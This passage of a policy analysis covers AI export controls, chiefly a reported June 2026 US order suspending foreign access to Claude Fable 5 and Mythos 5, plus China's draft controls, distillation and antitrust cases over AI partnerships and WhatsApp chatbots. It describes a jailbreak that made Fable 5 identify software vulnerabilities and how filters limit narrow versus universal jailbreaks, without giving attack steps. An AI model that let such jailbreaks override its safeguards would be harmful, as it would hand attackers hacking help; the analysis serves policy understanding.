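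A government that hosts such a data centre might hope to use it to enforce its own AI rules. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied which countries could do this. They listed 187 sites, or "cloud regions", that six large American and Chinese cloud companies were running in October 2023, and checked which AI chips each site offered.

Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had chips suited to training advanced models. Another 13 had only older chips, better suited to running finished models. The remaining countries had no AI chips in these companies' public clouds. The researchers suggest that the 15 countries with training chips could require an audit of a developer's algorithm and data before training starts, while the 13 with older chips could mainly control which systems run locally.

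The census counted sites instead of chips and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. It is also badly out of date. It found no AI chips in the United Arab Emirates, which now plans to build one of the world's largest AI campuses.

Rules on training are easy to avoid because users don't notice where a company trained its model. If Malaysia required a safety audit before training, the developer could train in Texas instead. Malaysia would have more leverage once a developer had spent billions there and could not move quickly. Brookings warns Washington about this leverage. But AI chips age fast, and the United States could respond by refusing export licences for the next generation.

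Rules on running models are more practical. Some services work better when the computers are near their users, and a government can require certain data to stay in the country. Indonesia could, for example, require hospitals to run triage software on local servers and let inspectors check the software's records there. An American cloud company would still have to obey American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data that the company holds anywhere in the world.

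Importing countries could most easily use data centres as a source of information. Norway already makes operators register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, so they are already doing much of this work. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) see the rule as a chance to tighten local oversight. A Malaysian regulator could ask for the same ownership records, and for how much computing power each customer uses, to find out which companies might be training large models in the country.

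## Export controls on access to models

A developer's government can cut off a customer's online access to a model in an evening, as the United States did in June 2026, because the customer has no copy of the model. A data centre that loses its chip licence, by contrast, can keep using the chips it already has. In October, China published draft controls that treat online access in almost the opposite way from the United States.

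### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 used an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model.

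Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company. The letter arrived on Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

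The rule covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could have blocked connections from other countries, but a connection from Seattle doesn't show whether the user is an American engineer or a Canadian one on a work visa. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

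Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5 only. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to add others, including foreign ones.

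### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) for Fable 5 and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's version of events and that of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, the letter was a last resort. He claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

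Anthropic described the same jailbreak as minor. After reviewing Amazon's evidence, it reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could still get the same capabilities elsewhere.

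A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a narrow jailbreak would usually unlock only routine work. Testers had found no universal jailbreak by the end of June. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small, and one successful jailbreak is some evidence that others exist.

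The government published none of its evidence, so its case is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to CAISI. Yet Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its own account. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

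Judging by the settlement, the technical problem was fairly easy to fix. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. His statement is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that developers need no approval.

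### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government asked for a limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the public had access to the model. OpenAI announced that launch the same day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Most foreign customers waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The GPT-5.6 delay did less damage because they had not yet built the model into their work. It also left less to challenge in court, because OpenAI had agreed to a government request without being ordered to. A quiet delay before launch disrupts importers less than a public shutdown afterwards, but a host government can repeat it much more easily.

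### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export controls usually come from published rules that apply to every seller. BIS can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off access for every foreign national in the world.

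Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in a list of countries that includes China and Russia. The letter applied worldwide, so it covered a hospital in Oslo as well as a Chinese intelligence agency. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use, but they know of no earlier case in which the regulation supported a worldwide restriction.

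The law also covers "deemed exports". If an American engineer shows a controlled design to a Chinese citizen in Texas, the law treats this as sending the design to China. The rule applies only if the engineer "releases" technology or source code. Whether Anthropic releases anything when Fable 5 answers a question depends on what the controlled item is.

| What might count as the export | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
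|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, or anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreigners who ask for them | The letter named two models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had previously treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

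The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers could themselves be exports. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items, so an answer that contains a working attack could qualify. It would be odd for the law to cover the instructions for a hacking tool but not a service that writes them on request. If Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop such answers, the government could argue that only a complete ban would.

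The case against treating all access as an export is stronger. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have relied on to offer software over the internet without a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights or code. The House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

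Treasury has a broader emergency power, which it has already used to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law that grants this power exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. No existing statute clearly authorizes the June order.

Four members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies, what facts would justify lifting the restriction, and who would decide. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters don't follow the process that the State, Defense and Energy departments use to review licence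 applications.

Speed is a fair reason to skip consultation when a weapon might be spreading, but a weaker one for a letter that stayed in force for 18 days, because other departments could have reviewed it in that time. Kessler also told the committee that developers who ignore the voluntary review now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Officials can use that threat more easily if they do not have to consult anyone.

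### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law.

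Such cases are difficult to win. The 2018 law exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court, so a customer has to show that officials acted outside their powers altogether. Judges also often defer to the government on national security. No judge had to decide this case because Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

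The case left the legal question open. A government can restrict a model for a few weeks, settle with the developer and lift the restriction before a court can rule. A foreign customer would have no faster route to a ruling than Legion did.

### What importers lost

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models stopped in the middle of tasks at some businesses that already used them in their daily work. The damage was probably smaller than it might have been, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. A withdrawal after two years of use would be far more disruptive, because by then a bank might have rewritten its software around one model and laid off the people who used to do the work.

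Woodward and Rogoyski found that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, and that companies' plans for supplier problems had not anticipated this one. Those plans assume a fault that the supplier will repair. Here Anthropic's computers worked, but the company would have broken the law by switching the models back on.

The restriction took access to the models away from defenders but may not have taken it from attackers, because a criminal group that uses stolen American accounts or an open-weight model does not apply for an export licence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restriction. Their companies may sell products that depend on such models, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because security teams also need to know about software flaws to repair them.

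### Allied reactions and promises of access

The shutdown alarmed allied governments. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported similar concern among European and Canadian leaders. Britain had a particular reason to be annoyed, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

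Woodward and Rogoyski advise importers to negotiate standing guarantees, as countries already do for energy and defence supplies. They recommend asking for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. They also suggest that contracts require notice and help with moving to another supplier.

A contract with the developer can only partly protect a customer against losing access. If a Danish hospital group had negotiated 60 days' notice before any withdrawal, Anthropic could not have honoured that clause in June without risking criminal penalties, because the order took effect as soon as it arrived. Anthropic could still have refunded fees, returned the group's data and paid for a replacement. Clauses requiring these remedies are useful because the developer can honour them even when its government orders it to withdraw access.

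Only the US government can promise continued access to models, and it could later break that promise. A written agreement would at least make breaking it politically harder, and an exemption drafted in advance would be quicker to apply than the one Lutnick improvised two weeks into the shutdown. The promise would be most believable if the US stood to lose something by breaking it. The Netherlands, for example, could ask for access in return for continuing to supply the lithography machines that the American chip industry needs. Kenya has much less to offer and would probably do better negotiating as part of a group.

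The June settlement shows that the US government had more bargaining power than Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's published commitments include early testing, information and research support for the government, but no notice or compensation for customers if it issues another order. Anthropic also called for a "durable, transparent process" set out in law, which would help foreign customers too if Congress adopted it. In *Fable and Mythos are back*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that the administration had lifted the controls without creating transparent rules for future releases.

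### Distillation

A host government may also want to restrict access because customers can use a model to build a rival. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without needing the strong model's weights.

An example with invented figures shows why companies that pay for frontier training worry about rivals training on their models' answers. Suppose a rival asks two million questions and gets answers averaging 2,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, those four billion tokens cost $100,000, while a frontier training programme can cost hundreds of millions. The rival still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it, and it copies only what appears in the answers, but it can save a great deal of experimentation.

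Distillation also weakens chip controls. Even if the United States limits the chips that a Chinese developer can buy, the developer can make up some of the disadvantage by buying answers from an American model trained on better chips and training its own model on those answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

In court, the Commerce Department might have argued that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay offers a good reply. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from one to something like its source code. If the possibility of such difficult copying does not make a program an export, it is unclear why it should make access to a model one.

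A ban on foreigners is also a poor way to prevent distillation. A determined company can open accounts through intermediaries, including American ones, while a school in Ghana loses access and distillation becomes little harder. Developers can instead look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, and Fable 5 already diverted some suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. If hosts conclude that developers can't stop distillation themselves, importers should expect identity checks like those the November chip rule already requires of data centres.

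### China's draft controls

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of their list of controlled technologies on 16 October. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including core language-model technology, AI agents, computing clusters, chip design, and tools that find software vulnerabilities or write malicious code. The ministry told reporters that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

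Companies could not export technologies on the prohibited list, and would need a licence to export those on the restricted list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, lists as prohibited the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, but few importers would have expected to buy either.

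The rules for ordinary models depend on how the model reaches the customer. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* gives the ministry's explanation, which differs sharply from the American letter.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | US letter of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Needed a licence | Outside the controls |
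| The developer's own cloud in another country | Needed a licence | Simplified procedure, possibly an automatic licence |
| Installation on the customer's computers | Needed a licence | May need a licence if it transfers restricted technology |
| Weights that are already public | Did not arise, as both models were closed | Outside the controls |

A Brazilian bank, for example, could use an Alibaba model online without a licence, or download one that Alibaba had already published. Alibaba might need permission to install an unpublished model in the bank's own data centre in São Paulo. It is less clear whether Alibaba would need permission to publish a new model for anyone to download. The exemption covers technology that is already public, but the ministry has offered simpler licensing for exports of open-source technology, which implies that some of those exports would need a licence.

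The draft therefore leaves open the routes that earn Chinese companies money and keep customers dependent on them, and puts conditions on some routes that would let a customer run the model independently. This suits Beijing commercially and fits earlier reports. In July, officials were considering limits on foreign downloads of the most advanced models while keeping online access open, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Even with an exemption for online access, importers have no guarantee that it will continue, since Beijing could still order a company to stop serving foreigners.

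The exemption also suggests that the Chinese government worries less than the US government about distillation, perhaps because many Chinese models are already free to download. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft was published, including transfers already under way.

### Encryption and satellite navigation

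The United States has tried to control software exports before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition, so American companies often sold foreigners a weaker version with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in about eight days by using more than a hundred computers to try them.

US export controls on encryption failed because the mathematics was public and programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves. American companies also complained about lost sales, and the government had removed most of the limits by 2000. Open-weight models are similarly hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Fable 5 is easier to control because its weights are secret and running it takes a data centre. Controls on hosted models can therefore last longer, even if competitors eventually catch up.

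Satellite navigation is closer to hosted access because one government controlled a service that everyone else used. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until May 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Russia revived its own system, China built BeiDou and the EU built Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, because it never fully trusted American assurances.

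Galileo shows how slow such a response can be. EU governments agreed to fund it in 2002, and it began offering services only at the end of 2016. Once the satellites were in orbit, though, Galileo was about as good as GPS, and phones now use both at once. A European language model that took fourteen years to build would be badly out of date. Even if it matched the best models at release, Europe would have to keep building expensive successors to stay at the frontier.

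### Do customers leave?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that "coercion invites exit", and that repeated coercion makes customers leave faster. Anthropic's sales don't show a rush to leave after June. The company took in about $16.9 billion from July to September, more than in the previous six months combined. Some foreign customers may have left while American sales grew, but about a third of Anthropic's revenue came from abroad in 2025, so a mass departure would have been easy to notice.

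Customers might stay with an American model because leaving could cost them more than another shutdown. Suppose a hypothetical German company would lose €100,000 a day without its American model, and another shutdown would last 19 days, costing it €1.9 million. A weaker model that no foreign government can switch off would cost it €5,000 a day in slower or poorer work, or about €1.8 million a year. The company would save money by switching only if a shutdown were almost certain every year.

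A backup is much better value. If keeping a second model ready costs the company €100,000 a year and cuts its loss during a shutdown from €100,000 to €20,000 a day, the company saves €1.52 million per shutdown. The backup is then worth paying for once the yearly chance of a shutdown passes about 7%. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different host countries, and an open-weight model as a last resort. They also advise testing the switch regularly, since an untested backup may not work.

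Chinese developers could gain from the June order even if nobody abandons American models. A company that looks for a second supplier outside American jurisdiction will often end up with a Chinese one. Each new American shutdown would make that second supplier more valuable, and some customers might start giving it work they would otherwise have sent to their American one. Chinese models were already spreading abroad because of lower prices and better performance, so the order does not explain all of their growth.

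Governments have to plan for worse cases than companies do. A three-week interruption in peacetime might do a defence ministry little harm, but losing the same model during a war could be disastrous, and wartime is also when a host is most likely to keep its best models for itself. Governments, not phone makers, paid for the Galileo and BeiDou satellite navigation systems. If the June order leads anyone to pay for an expensive alternative to American models, it will probably be a government protecting itself against a crisis.

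## Competition policy in host and importing countries

A customer can protect itself with a second supplier only if other good suppliers exist and it can switch to them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to keep markets open in this way. It can stop a company from buying its rivals, agreeing with them not to compete, or using its control of one market to shut them out of another, but it allows a company to grow large by making a better product.

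### Where market power comes from

A company has market power if it can raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. Nvidia's market power in chips comes partly from software. Programmers have spent almost twenty years writing tools for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a customer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider in a year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds discourage switching.

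Fixed costs are the main cause of concentration among model developers. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. Suppose a competitive model costs $1 billion a year to develop, and worldwide revenue from such models exceeds the cost of running them by $3 billion a year. Three equal developers would break even, and a fourth would lose money. If development costs rose to $3 billion a year, only one developer could break even. In practice, rivals also cut prices, which leaves less money to cover development.

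A lead in models is easier to lose than Nvidia's lead in chips. Distillation and open weights let followers catch up for much less money, and a software company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code.

A company can also gain market power by controlling how people reach chatbots, since many people use whichever one is already on their phone. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. In Brazil, WhatsApp has more than 150 million users and is on 99% of smartphones, according to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* (2026). A company that owns such a channel can favour its own chatbot there, even if it is mediocre.

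### What each kind of country can order

A host country can change what a company owns because the company's managers and most of its assets are under the jurisdiction of the host's courts. In November 2024, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. The department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI stakes in March 2025. That September, the judge refused to order the sale of Chrome, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine. The judge banned exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

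An importing country usually regulates only how a company behaves in its own market. It can require the company to make its products work with competing ones (interoperability), limit switching fees, let users choose their default chatbot, or open an app to rivals. The company can comply in that country without changing what it does elsewhere.

Importers have occasionally gone further. In 2022 the CMA made Meta sell Giphy, an American library of animated images. Meta had paid $315 million for it and sold it for $53 million. It could accept that loss because Giphy was a tiny part of its business and the British market was valuable. The CMA would have much more trouble enforcing an order to break up Meta itself.

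### The FTC study and what followed

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal antitrust agencies, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also built models that competed with their partners'.

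In return for their money, the cloud companies received "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", according to a report quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so an investor could gain both a share of a promising rival and a large customer with the same money.

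The staff worried that other developers could struggle to get computing power and engineers, that OpenAI and Anthropic could find it costly to change cloud provider, and that the cloud companies could see sensitive information about their partners' technology and business. The staff described these as possible harms and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or order any company to change its contracts.

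*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) agreed only in part with the FTC's report on the AI sector. Ferguson became the agency's chair days later. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* predicted that the new administration would examine the sector more closely, because Trump and the Republican commissioners had called for tougher action against large technology companies. But in July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

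Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership themselves. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, but kept the right to match other offers. It gave up that second right in October, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI probably wanted more computing power than Microsoft could supply, so the change is only weak evidence that the FTC's attention had an effect. OpenAI also remained closely tied to Microsoft as a customer.

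### The argument for national champions

Large companies have often argued that antitrust cases help foreign competitors. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

The argument has some force for frontier AI because training depends on scale. If a court split OpenAI in two, each half would have about half the chips for its next training run, while Moonshot AI and Alibaba would keep all of theirs. But few antitrust remedies break up a company. When a court stops Google from paying phone makers to exclude other chatbots, Google's researchers have as many chips as before.

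Protection can also make a company worse. In a 2024 speech, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, cited Boeing as a national champion whose quality had declined without domestic competition. China has not always protected its own champions. In 2021 its market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on competing platforms. Alibaba still went on to build some of the world's most widely used open-weight models.

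### Agreements to slow down

A law would impose the waiting period that Amodei proposed, so developers who obeyed it would face little antitrust risk. A private agreement to wait would be much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would release a new model for six months, a court might well treat that as an agreement to limit output. Executives can go to prison for such agreements, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

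In US antitrust law, safety is a poor defence for agreements that restrict competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers, and only Congress can decide otherwise. AI developers would face the same objection if they defended such an agreement by arguing that competition itself makes AI dangerous.

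A developer can delay a model on its own, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait, and competitors can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Competitors can also share information about attacks and write common tests, and courts would normally weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. A promise not to release any model that fails a common test is harder to classify, because it sets a minimum standard of quality, as many industries do, but also keeps products off the market.

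The US government could remove much of this uncertainty. The Defense Production Act lets federal officials approve voluntary agreements between companies to support national defence, which gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement between AI developers would need narrow limits, since meetings about release dates could easily turn to prices. Officials would have to attend the meetings and end the agreement once it was no longer needed.

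An American antitrust exemption would not bind other countries. The EU applies its competition law to foreign companies' agreements when they affect its market, though it allows some restrictive agreements whose benefits reach consumers. The European Commission would have to decide whether a joint delay by American companies was good for Europeans. Because importers gain from precautions they don't have to pay for, the Commission would have good reason to conclude that it was.

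### How China kept Manus

China reviewed Manus on national-security grounds rather than competition grounds, but the case shows how far a state can go to keep control of technology developed at home. Manus makes an AI agent built partly on other companies' models. Its founders moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in June 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

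On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, banned the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under investment rules that took effect in 2021. Under those rules, a foreign buyer must notify the government before taking control of a company with important technology. The three-stage review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases.

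The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Zhou suggests that officials objected to the loss of technology, data and engineers, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese law.

China did not obviously have jurisdiction. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that the rules cover investments inside China, while Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The law firm O’Melveny noticed that the order referred to the Manus "project" and not to any particular legal entity. China may have chosen this wording to get around the jurisdiction problem.

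China also had leverage over Manus's founders. In March officials summoned two of them to Beijing and later barred both from travelling abroad, according to Quartz (2026). Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that by September Manus was independent again under its original team. The separation also required Manus to delete some users' data from the period since late December 2025, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026).

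Registering a company's headquarters abroad therefore protects it less from its country of origin than many founders had assumed. But Trivium warns that if Beijing is too strict, founders may avoid starting companies in China.

Importing countries can use similar laws to keep the few promising developers they have. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a foreign takeover of an AI company, though Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014. But start-up investors often expect to earn their money by selling to a large foreign buyer. If the government might forbid the sale, they'll invest less or ask the company to move abroad before it becomes important.

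### Britain's review of Microsoft and OpenAI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did not decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition, because it concluded that it lacked the legal power to investigate the question. The regulator had begun looking at the partnership in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft helped bring him back.

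British merger law applies when one company gains a new degree of control over another. The lowest degree is "material influence" over the other company's policy, and a higher one is control in practice. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to control it, so there was no recent increase in control to review. The CMA added that this finding did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

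Critics noted that the government wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth and had replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive in January 2025. That may have made officials more cautious. But the partnership was also changing during the investigation, and OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

Germany's competition authority decided in November 2023 that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had probably given it significant influence over the company, but that German merger law did not apply because OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time of the investment. Importing countries generally face this problem, because an AI developer can become important to their economies years after a foreign company has bought influence over it, and by then the period for reviewing the deal has usually passed.

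### The WhatsApp cases

Importing countries have had more success policing companies' conduct. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms banning AI providers from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to connect their own systems to the app. Existing providers had until 15 January 2026 to leave, after which Meta AI would be the only such chatbot on WhatsApp. A bank or airline could still use a chatbot to answer its own customers.

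Italy acted first. Its competition authority had opened a case in July 2025 about how Meta built its AI service into WhatsApp, and it extended the case to the new terms in November. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) gives two grounds for the order: the terms appeared to be an abuse of a dominant position, and they could do serious and irreparable harm before the investigation ended. Such an order, called an interim measure, preserves competition while the authority decides the case.

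Under EU law, courts usually require proof that competitors cannot do without a company's property before forcing the company to share it. But in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the EU's top court held that this condition doesn't apply to a platform that its owner developed for other companies to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* argues that WhatsApp's business interface is such a platform. Meta had opened it to outside companies, including AI providers, and then shut out the ones that competed with its own chatbot.

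Brazil's competition authority, CADE, followed with its own order on 12 January 2026, after complaints from two chatbot providers, Luzia and Zapia. Meta obtained a court injunction against the order, but a federal judge later revoked the injunction, finding that Meta's ban would create an artificial monopoly for Meta AI inside WhatsApp. On 4 March, CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order. It found that the case against Meta was credible, that a total ban was disproportionate, and that the order did Meta little harm because it only kept things as they had been.

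Meta then let rivals stay if they paid. In April CADE decided that the charges broke its order, because a price that drives competitors away can have the same effect as a ban. It upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) until Meta complied. Meta argued that the order did not forbid charging and that its fee was reasonable.

The European Commission had opened its own case on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. Meta offered the same kind of paid access there from March. On 9 June 2026 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). To impose interim measures, the Commission, like Italy, had to show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. It had used this power only once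 before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

| Authority | First interim order | Meta's response | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24 December 2025 | Let rival chatbots continue serving Italian users | Investigation continuing when the order was made |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | Appealed, then charged for access | Order upheld in March and a daily fine in April |
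| European Union | 9 June 2026 | Said it would appeal | Free access until a final decision, or June 2029 at the latest |
| United Kingdom | None yet | – | Investigation opened on 9 December 2026 |

Meta said chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, and that rivals could reach customers without WhatsApp. It also complained that OpenAI and other giants would get a product for free that many European companies pay for. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

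Meta's strongest objection is to the price. A chatbot that exchanges dozens of messages a day with each user costs WhatsApp money, and a fee that covered those costs might be fairer than free access. But working out the right fee could take a regulator many months, and small competitors might have left the market by then. Free access is therefore reasonable as a temporary rule, though it would be harder to justify permanently.

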